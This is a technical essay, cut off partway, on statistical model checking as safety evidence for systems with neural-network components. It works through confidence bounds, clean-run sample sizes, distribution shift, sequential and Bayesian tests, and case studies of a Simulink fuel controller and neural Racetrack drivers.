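# Statistical model checking and confidence-bounded sampling as safety evidence for learned components

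## What statistical model checking does and what its bound says

Statistical model checking is a method for measuring how often a system breaks a stated rule. An engineer writes the rule in an exact notation, runs the system many times under randomly drawn conditions, counts the runs that break the rule, and converts the count into a bound on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence. Younes and Simmons published one of the original papers in 2002, when the method was mainly aimed at computer models too large to check completely. The method only requires that the system can be run, so engineers now also use it on machines that contain neural networks. Computing the bound is easier than determining whether it can support a claim that such a machine is safe.

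Most of these machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment, such as an engine controller, an autopilot or a warehouse robot. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes them as digital or discrete components interacting with a continuous environment. Many of these systems now include a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules written by a programmer. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image and one that picks the steering angle.

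### Why exhaustive checking runs out

Statistical model checking takes its name from ordinary model checking, an older method that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a finite model of a system meets a specification. The checker searches every state the model can reach for a violation. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of steps that leads there, which makes it very useful for finding obscure bugs. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field, and chip designers rely on the method.

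The problem is the number of states. Tripakis (2019) works through the arithmetic in the lecture slides *Formal System Modeling*. Ten processes running in parallel, with ten states each, have 10^10 combined states, and twenty have 10^20. A program with only three 32-bit integer variables has 2^96 states, which is more than 10^28. Engineers call this the state-space explosion. They have greatly increased the size of the systems they can check despite it, for instance by handling whole sets of states at once or by replacing the system with a simpler one that can do everything the original can do.

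Learned components make this problem worse. A small colour image, 100 by 100 pixels with eight bits per colour channel, can take 256^30,000 values, a number with more than 72,000 digits. Speeds and distances are real numbers, so they have infinitely many possible values unless they are rounded. The shortcuts that make ordinary software feasible to check also need an explicit model. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) observe that AI systems are often too opaque to provide one, and that the practical alternative is to treat the system as a black box and simulate it. Nobody has a finite model of everything that pedestrians do around a car, either. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, name both black-box components and complex surroundings as reasons why full verification of such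 systems has long been intractable. Their software uses proofs for the components that allow them and accepts test results for the rest.

Statistical model checking relies on sampling, so it can't give a definite yes or no on whether a system meets its specification. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) describes the method as a trade-off between testing and formal verification. This is about right, since the method checks a finite set of runs, as in testing, against the kind of exact specification used in verification.

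### From a written rule to a count of failures

The rule has to be exact enough for a program to mark each run without human judgement. Temporal logic supplies the notation. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic, chiefly "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic, a variant in wide use for cyber-physical systems, applies these operators to measured quantities and attaches time limits to them. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, give this requirement for a car's automatic transmission:

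G[0,12] ( speed > 45 → F[1,4] ( rpm < 2700 ) )

G means "always", F means "eventually", the square brackets hold a time window in seconds, and the arrow means "if ... then". The whole formula means that at every moment in the next 12 seconds, if the car is going faster than 45 metres per second, then the engine is turning at fewer than 2,700 revolutions per minute at some moment between one and four seconds later.

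The English sentence that accompanies this formula asks for something stronger, namely that the engine speed should "remain below" 2,700 within four seconds. The formula doesn't require it to remain anywhere. An engine that dips to 2,699 for an instant and then races back up passes. To demand a lasting change, the writer has to put an "always" inside the "eventually", as Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, do for a robot that comes within one metre of an obstacle:

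G[0,60] ( distance < 1 → F[0,50] G[0,30] ( distance ≥ 1.5 ) )

This formula requires the robot to stay at least 1.5 metres away for 30 consecutive seconds, starting at some moment in the 50 seconds after the encounter. The English version puts the 30 seconds "within the next 50 seconds", but the formula lets them start at second 50 and end at second 80. Such mismatches affect the final result because the bound applies to the formula as written, even if its writer meant something else.

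The transmission formula also determines how long a run must last. Its outer window is 12 seconds and its inner window reaches four seconds further, so 16 seconds of driving are enough to decide whether a run passes. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, call a property bounded if a finite run can decide it, and the basic method covers only bounded properties. "The robot never falls over", with no time limit, is much harder to check by sampling because no finite run can confirm it.

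A car that never exceeds 45 metres per second (162 kilometres an hour) passes automatically because the "if" condition is never met. A thousand simulated trips through town would all pass without testing the gearbox above that speed.

The choice of conditions matters, so the engineer next specifies a probability distribution over everything that can vary from run to run, such as the initial speed, the gradient, the driver's use of the pedals, the weather and the sensor noise. The computer draws one set of conditions at random and runs the system, usually in a simulator. A monitoring program evaluates the formula on the recording and scores the run as a pass or a fail. The engineer repeats this n times with fresh, independent draws and computes a bound from the number of failures.

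Each run of the system, however complicated the system is, gives a pass or a fail, like the toss of a coin with unknown bias. Legay and Delahaye point out that the running time therefore depends on how many runs the engineer wants and how long each one takes, not on the size of the state space. The system can even have infinitely many states.

Statistical model checking needs a model that gives a probability for every choice. Legay and Delahaye attach a "big warning" that the method does not work on models that mix chance with open choices. For example, a traffic model might allow the car ahead to brake or not to brake without giving a probability for either. There is then no distribution to sample from, and each way of assigning the probabilities produces a different failure probability. A common shortcut is to make all the options equally likely, but that adds an assumption about how drivers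 behave. The principled alternative is to look for the worst way of resolving the choices, which takes a lot of computation. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) reports that one earlier algorithm, which gave a guarantee for models with open choices and no time limit, would have had to simulate a 12-state system for longer than the age of the universe. The paper's own algorithm often gives reasonably precise answers within minutes, but it requires finitely many states and a known lower limit on the probability of any single step, and a city street has neither.

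### Two meanings of "sound"

Verification and statistics researchers both call their methods sound, but they mean different things by it, and a reader who confuses the two meanings will mistake an estimate for a proof.

A sound verifier declares a system safe only if every behaviour of its model satisfies the property. It may fail to certify a safe system because it overestimates what the system can do. It does not use a probability distribution, so a very rare failure counts as much as a frequent one.

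*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) defines the statistical soundness of a sampling procedure through its coverage. If the whole test campaign were repeated many times with fresh random runs, and a confidence interval (a range for the failure probability) were computed each time, the coverage would be the share of those intervals that contain the true value. A procedure is statistically sound if its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, whatever the true value is. At 95% confidence, a sound procedure may still give an interval that misses the true value in one campaign out of twenty.

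The guarantee must hold whatever the true value is, and the interval that most people learn first, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not meet that requirement. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the estimated failure probability and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0. But a system that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. For that system, the interval misses the true value in at least 37% of campaigns, although its nominal error rate is 5%. The interval is least reliable for probabilities near zero, the range that matters in safety engineering, yet several tools for statistical model checking use it or a close variant.

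The confidence level describes how often the procedure goes wrong over many campaigns, not the probability that this particular system meets the target. To say "there is a 95% probability that this car's controller is good enough", an assessor would need a prior belief about controllers, and the procedure uses none.

### How many clean runs

Safety tests often aim for no failures at all, and this case needs very little arithmetic. Let p be the true failure probability. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants a system as bad as p to get through the whole campaign with probability at most δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level:

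(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(1 − p) is negative. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p clean runs for 95% confidence.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
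| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 (about 3 million) | 35 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2,995,732,273 (about 3 billion) | 95 years |

A fast simulator on many computers can manage the middle row. Three billion physical trials are another matter, as developers of self-driving cars discovered.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% multiplies the number of runs by about one and a half, since ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(0.01) is about −4.6, whereas lowering the bound on the failure probability by a factor of ten multiplies the number of runs by ten.

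A system that meets the requirement can easily fail the clean-run test. A controller with a failure probability of 1 in 2,000, half the limit in the first row of the table, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure probability of about 1 in 58,000. A developer who patches the software after a failure has a new system, and the count starts again from zero. If the patches don't change the failure probability and the developer repeats the campaign until one is clean, a system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 64% chance of passing within twenty attempts. The 5% error applies to a single campaign that is planned in advance and reported whatever its result.

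The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Sixty consecutive minutes of one drive share the same weather, road and slightly misaligned camera, so they provide far less evidence than sixty separate one-minute runs, each under new conditions.

### When some runs fail

If failures occur, the tester needs an interval around the observed failure rate. Testers commonly use two statistically sound methods, which require very different numbers of samples.

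Hoeffding's inequality, which in this setting also goes by the name of the Okamoto bound, limits how far an observed rate can stray from the true one. After n runs, the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The formula is popular because it is easy to compute before the first run. It always allows for the worst case, a system that fails about half of its runs, where the observed failure rate varies most.

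Clopper and Pearson's interval uses the binomial distribution itself. The upper end is the failure probability at which so few failures, or fewer, would occur with probability only δ/2. The lower end is the failure probability at which so many, or more, would occur with probability δ/2. In terms of the beta distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, k failures in n runs give the interval

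from B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1) to B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. With no failures the lower end is simply zero. The zero-failure formula is a special case of this: set k to zero, put the whole of δ on the upper end, and the upper end becomes 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the same inequality solved for p. (Someone who insists on a two-sided interval has to use δ/2, and then needs 3,688 clean runs instead of 2,995 to reach 1 in 1,000.)

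Budde and colleagues compare Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper-Pearson interval at 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.01, meaning that the estimate should lie within one percentage point of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper-Pearson interval requires at most 9,701, which is the number needed when half of the runs fail. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval and advise against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities.

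For rare failures, the difference is much larger than a factor of two. If all 18,445 runs pass, Hoeffding's interval still reaches 0.01, because its width doesn't depend on the result, while Clopper and Pearson's interval stops at 0.0002, fifty times lower. In the first row of the table, the binomial calculation needs 2,995 clean runs to show that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million. The number of runs it needs grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p, where p is the target failure probability, so the gap widens tenfold each time p falls tenfold. A safety target that looks infeasible with Hoeffding's inequality can therefore take only a week of computing with the binomial calculation, which gives the same guarantee.

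Clopper and Pearson's guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Stopping whenever the interval looks narrow enough invalidates it, so testers who want to stop early need sequential tests designed for that.

### Which distribution the bound covers

None of these formulas contains the number of possible inputs, so the method works even when nobody can enumerate them. This makes it attractive for learned components. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a town of 100,000. For the same reason, 2,995 clean runs rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 whether the system has ten possible inputs or infinitely many. The failing conditions have some total probability p under the distribution that the tester samples from, and p is the only property of the system that affects the count of failures.

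But p is the total probability of failure, and it applies to only one distribution of runs. Because p is a total, it can be low even if the component always fails in some rare situation. Suppose a perception network always fails when the low sun is directly behind a cyclist, which happens in one run out of 10,000. A campaign of 2,995 runs has a 74% chance of missing this case. The bound of 1 in 1,000 is still correct, but a fleet that makes a million trips a day from the same distribution would have about 100 failures a day, all involving cyclists with the sun behind them. A sound verifier could not have returned a verdict without finding this case.

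An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 110 kilometres an hour. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the conditions the system meets in use, so it describes how often each condition occurs. Two fleets of identical cars can share a design domain but have quite different profiles if one operates in Arizona and the other in Scotland. They will then have different failure probabilities, even though they run the same software. Sampling evenly from the design domain, as testers may be tempted to do when nobody has measured the profile, gives a bound for a profile in which drizzle, fog and clear skies are equally common.

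There is a simple inequality for how much a mismatch can cost. Let Q be the distribution that the tester sampled, P the distribution in use, and F the set of conditions under which the system fails. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. F is such an event, so P(F) and Q(F) differ by no more than this distance, and therefore

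P(F) ≤ Q(F) + TV(P, Q).

The failure probability in use is at most the failure probability in testing plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, P and Q. This also holds when failure is partly random under given conditions, provided that the same conditions give the same probability of failure in testing and in use. An imperfect simulator violates this condition, but the bound still holds if P and Q describe complete runs, including everything the car and its surroundings do. The distance then includes the simulator's errors.

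Suppose the test bound is 0.0001, which requires 29,956 clean runs at 95% confidence, and the distance is 0.01, meaning that no event is more than one percentage point more likely in use than in testing. Even with this match, which would please most engineers, the bound in use is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, about a hundred times the test bound. Nearly all of it comes from the mismatch, which further testing doesn't reduce. Three billion clean runs would lower the test bound to a billionth but leave the bound in use at about 0.01.

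The inequality is pessimistic, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 dry runs and once in 100 runs in heavy rain. The tester draws heavy rain 1% of the time, so the overall failure probability in testing is 0.00011. The customer operates where heavy rain falls 20% of the time, and the failure probability there is 0.0020, eighteen times higher. The distance between the two distributions is 0.19, so the inequality would have allowed a failure probability of up to 0.1901. The bound is this loose because it assumes nothing about where the failures lie, and the worst case can occur. If 1% of trips encounter a road layout that never appeared in testing, and the system fails on all of them, the failure rate in use is the test rate plus almost exactly 0.01. A tester who knows the failure rate in each kind of weather can get a much closer estimate by reweighting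 those rates to match the weather in use, as long as the weather is what changed.

Mismatches can also arise inside a simulator, even when the controller and the simulator stay the same. Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on simulated roads made up of four pieces: a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. To save computing time, they ran the controller 1,000 times on each piece and combined the results into estimates for longer roads, reweighting the runs to allow for the state in which the car would arrive from the previous piece. They then checked the estimates against 1,000 direct runs of each full road. Nearly all were close, but for one road, a straight followed by the other three pieces in random order, the estimated probability that the car would at some point hold a large steering angle for three steps was 0.1162 higher than the direct figure.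 By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 runs give the direct figure to within 0.043 at 95% confidence, so sampling error in the direct runs is unlikely to explain the gap. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to the starting states. On the full road, the car entered each piece at the speed and angle with which it had left the last one, and the states sampled for the separate pieces did not overlap enough with these for the reweighting to work.

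The car's own driving had produced the conditions it met next. In such a closed loop, the tester can choose the distribution of starting conditions, but the system influences everything after that. Changing the controller therefore changes the distribution of inputs, even on the same roads in the same weather.

The inequality is useful only once someone has estimated the distance. There is no direct way to do this for camera images or complete traffic scenes. Two finite samples from a continuous space will hardly ever share a single point, so counting would make any two samples look completely different. The assessor has to sort the conditions into categories, which hides differences within each category, or assume some smooth shape for the distributions. The zero-failure formula also works on field data for a single recognisable condition, but only if someone has thought to check for it.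 For example, if 299 randomly chosen trips include no roadworks, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one trip in 100 meets roadworks.

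## A fuel control system: sampling in place of exhaustive verification

Simulink, a program for building and simulating control systems as block diagrams, includes a demonstration model of a fuel controller for a petrol engine. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (2013), Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke used this model to show that sampling can handle a control system too complex for exhaustive methods. A shorter conference version appeared under the same title in 2010. The controller contains no neural network, but the procedure would be the same if it did.

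The controller sets how much fuel the injectors pump to keep the ratio of air to fuel close to 14.6. Its four sensors measure the throttle position, the engine speed, the pressure in the intake manifold and the oxygen in the exhaust. If one sensor fails, the controller detects the fault and compensates with a higher fuel rate. If two or more fail, it can't control the ratio reliably and shuts the engine down. Kim, Kim and Kim evaluated the same controller separately in *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems* and generated 8,266 lines of C code from the model.

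To have a probability to measure, Zuliani and colleagues added random faults to every sensor except the throttle sensor. The faults in each sensor arrive as a Poisson process, meaning at random moments with a fixed average rate, and each fault lasts one second. Nothing else varies. The throttle follows the same triangular pattern in every run, and the nominal engine speed never changes. The property, in the notation of the previous section with ¬ for "not", is

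¬ F[0,100] G[0,1] ( fuel flow = 0 )

The property holds if no full second without fuel begins during the first 100 seconds. Kim and colleagues explain that an engine stops after a second without fuel, which can cause a serious accident. A failed run doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake in the software, though, because the system is meant to shut down when two sensors fail. The failure probability therefore depends on how often the sensors fail as well as on the controller.

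### What a proof would have required

A sound verifier that allowed the sensors to fail at any time would soon find a sequence of faults that stops the engine, and would report that the property is false. Such sequences were already known to exist. It is more useful to know how likely they are, which one counterexample doesn't show.

Zuliani and colleagues put the limit of exhaustive methods for computing probabilities at roughly 10^7 to 10^8 states. The fuel controller has infinitely many states because it has real-valued variables that obey nonlinear equations. To use an exhaustive method, someone would first have to define mathematically exactly what Simulink does with each block, then replace the controller with a finite model that preserves the relevant behaviour, which is difficult to automate for Simulink models. Sampling avoids both steps because it runs the controller in Simulink's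 own simulator.

Exhaustive search is more natural for questions without probabilities. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software (extended version)* (2014) uses the same controller as a case study for bounded model checking, which examines every execution up to a fixed number of steps. The case study mainly examines how the air-fuel ratio changes after each of the four possible single-sensor failures. An engineer can list these four failures and require an acceptable result for all of them. By contrast, the result from Zuliani and colleagues allows some fault sequences to stop the engine, has a small chance of being wrong, and covers only one throttle pattern.

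### The results, and a second team's results

For each of four sets of fault rates, Zuliani and colleagues estimated the probability that a run passes. They required an interval that extended 0.01 either side of the estimate and had a 99% probability of containing the true value.

| Mean seconds between faults in the three sensors | Estimated probability of passing | Runs used |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 and 8 | 0.3558 | 15,205 |
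| 10, 8 and 9 | 0.8528 | 8,331 |
| 20, 10 and 20 | 0.9840 | 1,121 |
| 30, 30 and 30 | 0.9956 | 227 |

The team had no field data on sensor faults, and a sensor that fails every 30 seconds would be useless in a real car. The table shows how the controller behaves under the chosen fault rates, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a car's engine is to stop on the road.

It may not settle the matter even for the simulation. Kim and colleagues used the same property, one-second faults and the same mean times between faults. For the first row they estimated a pass probability of about 0.886, from roughly 6,700 runs in each of five repetitions, against 0.356 in the table. With intervals of 0.01 either side, chance can't explain a gap of 0.53. The two teams must have simulated different systems, and more runs would have narrowed the intervals without closing the gap. Neither team explains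 the difference. One possible cause is how the simulations handle a new fault in a sensor that has already failed. They could ignore the fault or extend the failure, and neither paper specifies which. Two one-second faults that start at different moments overlap for less than a second, so this detail could well determine how often the engine goes a full second without fuel.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

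Younes and Simmons, who helped found the method in 2002, tested whether the probability was above or below a threshold, without estimating it, and stopped sampling when the answer was clear. In 2004, Hérault and colleagues instead estimated the probability. They used a Hoeffding-type bound to fix the number of runs in advance and reported the share that passed.

The test that Younes and Simmons used is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Let q be the probability that a run passes, and suppose the requirement is that q is at least θ. No finite number of runs can reliably separate a system just above θ from one just below it, so the tester chooses a margin ε and compares q₀ = θ + ε with q₁ = θ − ε. Between these two values lies the indifference region, where the tester accepts either answer. After s passes and f failures, the likelihood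 ratio is

R = [ q₁^s (1 − q₁)^f ] / [ q₀^s (1 − q₀)^f ].

R is how many times more probable the observed results are for a system with pass probability q₁ than for one with q₀. The tester also chooses a target error rate α for rejecting a system with pass probability q₀ and a target β for accepting one with q₁. The tester rejects the system when R reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts it when R falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs it again. One of the actual error rates may be slightly above its target, but their sum never exceeds α + β.

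With θ = 0.90, ε = 0.05 and error rates of 5%, q₀ is 0.95, q₁ is 0.85, and the test stops when R rises to 19 or falls to 1/19, about 0.053. Each pass multiplies R by 0.85/0.95, or 0.895, and each failure multiplies it by 0.15/0.05, or 3. Suppose the first nine runs pass and the tenth fails. R falls to 0.37 after the ninth run, then jumps to 1.10, so the evidence is now slightly against the system. If every later run passes, R reaches 0.049 at run 38 and the test accepts. Without the failure, it would have accepted at run 27. If the first three runs had failed, it would have rejected after the third. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs between 90 and 100 runs.

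The number of runs that Wald's test saves over a fixed plan depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. Kim and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the fuel controller with error rates of 0.1% and a margin of 0.03. At a threshold of 0.7, well below their estimate of 0.886, the fixed plan used 1,764 runs on average and Wald's test used 128. At a threshold of 0.9, close to the estimate, the fixed plan used 807 and Wald's test used 787.

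Wald's test also wrongly accepted the controller in all five repetitions when the threshold was 0.99 and the margin was still 0.03, after fewer than 12 runs on average. With these settings, the upper value q₀ is 1.02, which is not a valid probability. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to the size of the indifference region, which makes the denominator of the test's ratio invalid when a run fails. The run counts support this explanation. Even at the loosest error rate, 10%, the test needs at least 37 passes in a row to accept, but it accepted after 5.6 runs on average, so a failed run probably triggered the acceptance. This mistake is easy to make in safety work, where thresholds are close to 1, but a program could catch it by checking that q₀ is below 1.

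### What depends on the prior

Zuliani and colleagues wanted to do without an indifference region, and used Bayesian statistics. Their method starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the tester believes about q before the first run. They used beta distributions, for which the arithmetic is simple. If the prior has parameters a and b, then after n runs with s passes the updated belief, or posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters a + s and b + n − s, and its mean is

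(s + a) / (n + a + b).

The algorithm places an interval of the chosen width around this mean and shifts the interval if it would extend past 0 or 1. It recalculates after each run and stops when the posterior probability of the interval exceeds the target. The table above used a uniform prior, with a = b = 1, so every value of q between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start.

This prior contributes little, as the last row of the table shows. The estimate of 0.9956 is 228/229, so s was 227 and every run passed. The interval is 0.98 to 1. The zero-failure formula of the previous section, which uses no prior, needs 228 clean runs to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 2%, so the uniform prior reduced the number of runs needed by one. Because no run failed, the 0.44% failure probability implied by the estimate comes entirely from the prior.

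The reported speed-up over the older method depends on which bound is used for comparison. The 2010 version compares these counts with 211,933 runs for the Hoeffding-type bound, and claims an advantage of two to three orders of magnitude when q is close to 1. The figure of 211,933 matches the formula 4 ln(2/δ)/ε², which requires eight times as many runs as Hoeffding's inequality. The 2013 version gives 23,026, which matches the one-sided form of the inequality, and reduces the claim to "up to two orders of magnitude". The two-sided form requires 26,492. A Clopper-Pearson interval with a fixed number of runs would need about 16,700 in the worst case, so the 15,205 runs in the first row are only a modest improvement. The large savings come in the last rows, where nearly all runs pass.

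The prior matters more when Zuliani and colleagues test a threshold. Their test computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed results if q is above θ divided by their probability if q is below θ, each averaged over the prior. It accepts the system when the factor exceeds 1,000, and they prove that the probability of a wrong decision is then at most 0.001 whatever the prior. With faults every 30 seconds and a threshold of 0.99, the test accepted after 239 runs, exactly the number of consecutive passes needed to bring the factor above 1,000 under a uniform prior.

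But a controller that fails in just over 1% of its runs, and so misses the requirement, has about a 9% chance of passing 239 runs in a row. This is consistent with the proof because the 0.001 is an average over all the unacceptable values of q, weighted by the prior, and a uniform prior puts most of its weight on controllers that would fail within a few runs. The tester needs 688 successful runs in a row to limit the error to 0.001 for every unacceptable value.

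The test also assumes a 50% prior probability that the controller meets the 0.99 requirement. After 239 clean runs, that probability rises to 99.9%. A tester who believed that all values of q were equally likely would start at 1% instead, and the same runs would raise that to only 91%.

Zuliani and colleagues accept that the choice of prior is subjective, but argue that this matters little because simulation is fast and enough data will outweigh a poor prior, unless the prior gives some values zero probability. That is reasonable for a model that takes about two and a half seconds per run, but much less reassuring for a physical system that can only be tried a few hundred times. They also repeated the tests with priors concentrated near the true value, which reduced the number of runs in one case from 710 to 255. However, they obtained those priors by first running their estimation algorithm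 on the same model, and the 255 doesn't include those earlier runs. For example, if an assessor used the posterior from the first 227 clean runs as the prior, a single new pass would satisfy the stopping rule in the last row.

### Whether tools keep their stated confidence

Averaging is also a problem in software that uses no prior. Budde and colleagues point out that many popular confidence intervals reach their stated coverage only on average over all possible values of the probability, which is not enough for statistical soundness. A method that covers the true value 99% of the time over nine-tenths of the range and 59% of the time over the remaining tenth has an average coverage of 95%. That tenth may lie near zero, where coverage matters most.

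Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools, using the tools' papers and, for some, their documentation or a current version. Eight can compute an interval for a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of these do so soundly, but three of the five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. Ten can run until the interval is as narrow as the user wants, but only two of these do so soundly, both using the Okamoto bound.

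Uppaal SMC, one of the eleven tools, uses the Clopper-Pearson interval in both of its modes, but the interval is sound only in the mode that fixes the number of runs in advance. In the other mode, the tool recomputes the interval after every run and stops when it is narrow enough. The interval is narrower when failures are few, so campaigns that happen to start with few failures tend to stop early, while their results still make the system look better than it is.

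For example, suppose the tester wants a 90% Clopper-Pearson interval no more than 0.1 wide, checks the width after every run, and stops once the interval is narrow enough. With no failures, testing stops after 29 runs, with an interval from 0 to 0.098. With one failure, it stops after 45 runs, and the interval's upper end is 0.101. If the system's true failure probability is 0.102, both intervals lie below it. The first outcome has a probability of 4.4% and the second 2.6%, so the upper end is too low in 7.0% of campaigns. With a fixed number of runs, this would happen in at most 5%.

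The Bayesian interval for the fuel controller has the same weakness when judged by coverage. If a controller fails in 2.1% of its runs, the algorithm has about a 1.3% chance of stopping either after 227 clean runs or after 329 runs with one failure. In both cases it reports a failure probability of at most 2%, so these two outcomes alone make it wrong more often than the nominal 1%. The posterior probability remains valid under repeated checking, but only for someone who holds the prior.

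Estimates of an average can be much less reliable when the quantity is unbounded or very uneven. Verification researchers call such quantities rewards, even when they measure a cost such as energy or delay. Budde and colleagues built a small model in which a rare path, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, carries a reward of 1,000, so the true mean is 1. For each set of 500 runs, they computed the textbook 95% interval, which is the sample mean plus or minus about two standard errors. The interval contained the true mean in only about 39% of cases, because 61% of the time none of the 500 runs took the rare path and the interval collapsed to the single point 0.

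They designed this example to be difficult, so they also tried 44 cases from a public collection of verification models, with 5,000 repetitions of 1,000 runs each. The shortfall was smaller but still common. The textbook interval's coverage was significantly below 95% in 10 of the 44 cases, with a low of 90.8%. When the software checked after every run, coverage was significantly too low in 16 cases, with a low of 72.3%.

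### Remedies, and bounds on more than the mean

To estimate a probability, Budde and colleagues recommend computing the number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval's worst case. If that requires too many runs, testers can sample in two steps. They use part of the permitted error probability to get a rough first interval, then calculate the number of runs needed for the worst case within it. For example, 90 pilot runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%. A tester who wants 95% confidence overall then has a 4% error probability left, and needs about 2,100 further runs to estimate the failure probability to within one percentage point, compared with 9,701 without the pilot. Testers can also check after every run, using a stricter confidence level that keeps the combined error of all the checks within the limit. Computing that level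 becomes very hard beyond a few hundred runs.

For means, they recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of results at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of runs at or below a value differs from the true share by no more than

Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

and this holds for all values simultaneously. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, Δ is 0.043. For an upper bound on the mean, the tester takes the lowest 4.3% of the results and replaces them with the largest value that the quantity can have. In the example with the rare path, 500 runs that all return 0 give an interval from 0 to about 61. This is a very wide interval around a true mean of 1, but it correctly reflects how little such runs reveal about a rare reward of 1,000. If the tester doesn't know the largest possible value, there is no upper bound at all, and the procedure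 can only give a lower one.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) later used the same inequality to bound other features of the distribution. These include quantiles, such as the value that 30% of runs don't exceed, and the conditional value-at-risk, such as the average over the worst 30% of runs. These measures are useful when the size of a failure matters, since a pass-or-fail count treats a robot that stops a centimetre too close to a person the same as one that hits them. Because the inequality covers the entire distribution, one set of runs supports all these bounds without dividing the permitted error among them.

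One of their test models, with 17 billion states, simulates a collector who draws coupons until the set is complete. From 1,000 runs, they estimated that the lowest 30% of runs need 8.71 draws on average, with an interval from 7.28 to 9.21. They could give only a lower bound of 11.82 for the mean over all runs, because the number of draws in a run has no upper limit.

The inequality is less practical for very rare outcomes. It can bound the worst 1 in 1,000 runs only if Δ is below 0.001, which takes about 1.8 million runs at 95% confidence. A tester checking one fixed limit, such as a minimum distance of half a metre, can instead count the runs that break it. If none do, 2,995 runs are enough to show with the same confidence that the limit is broken in at most 1 in 1,000 runs.

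## Neural-network controllers for a simulated car and a walking robot

In 2020, two research groups applied the same sampling procedure to systems controlled by neural networks. A group at Saarland University let trained networks drive a simulated car around a grid and described the method in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments to larger maps. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) tested networks that controlled a car, a floating magnet and a walking robot.

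### How a network turns choices into probabilities

The Saarland group used Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car starts at rest on a grid and has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the driver adds −1, 0 or 1 to the horizontal velocity and to the vertical velocity, which gives nine possible accelerations. The car then moves by its new velocity. To imitate a slippery road, Gros and colleagues gave each acceleration a 20% chance of failing, in which case the velocity stays the same.

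Racetrack is a Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions with partly random results. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions available in each state, and a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. This probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. Each state records the car's position and velocity, and whether it has crashed or finished. The model specifies the probability of slipping but not how the driver chooses among the nine actions, so the crash probability is undefined until someone defines the driver's behavior.

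In each state s, the trained network chooses an action π(s), and the car moves to state s′ with probability T(s, π(s), s′). The result is a Markov chain, in which every step has a known probability, and a tester can sample it like any other random system. If the network picks an unavailable action, the chain moves to an extra "stalled" state, which makes the mistake visible in the results.

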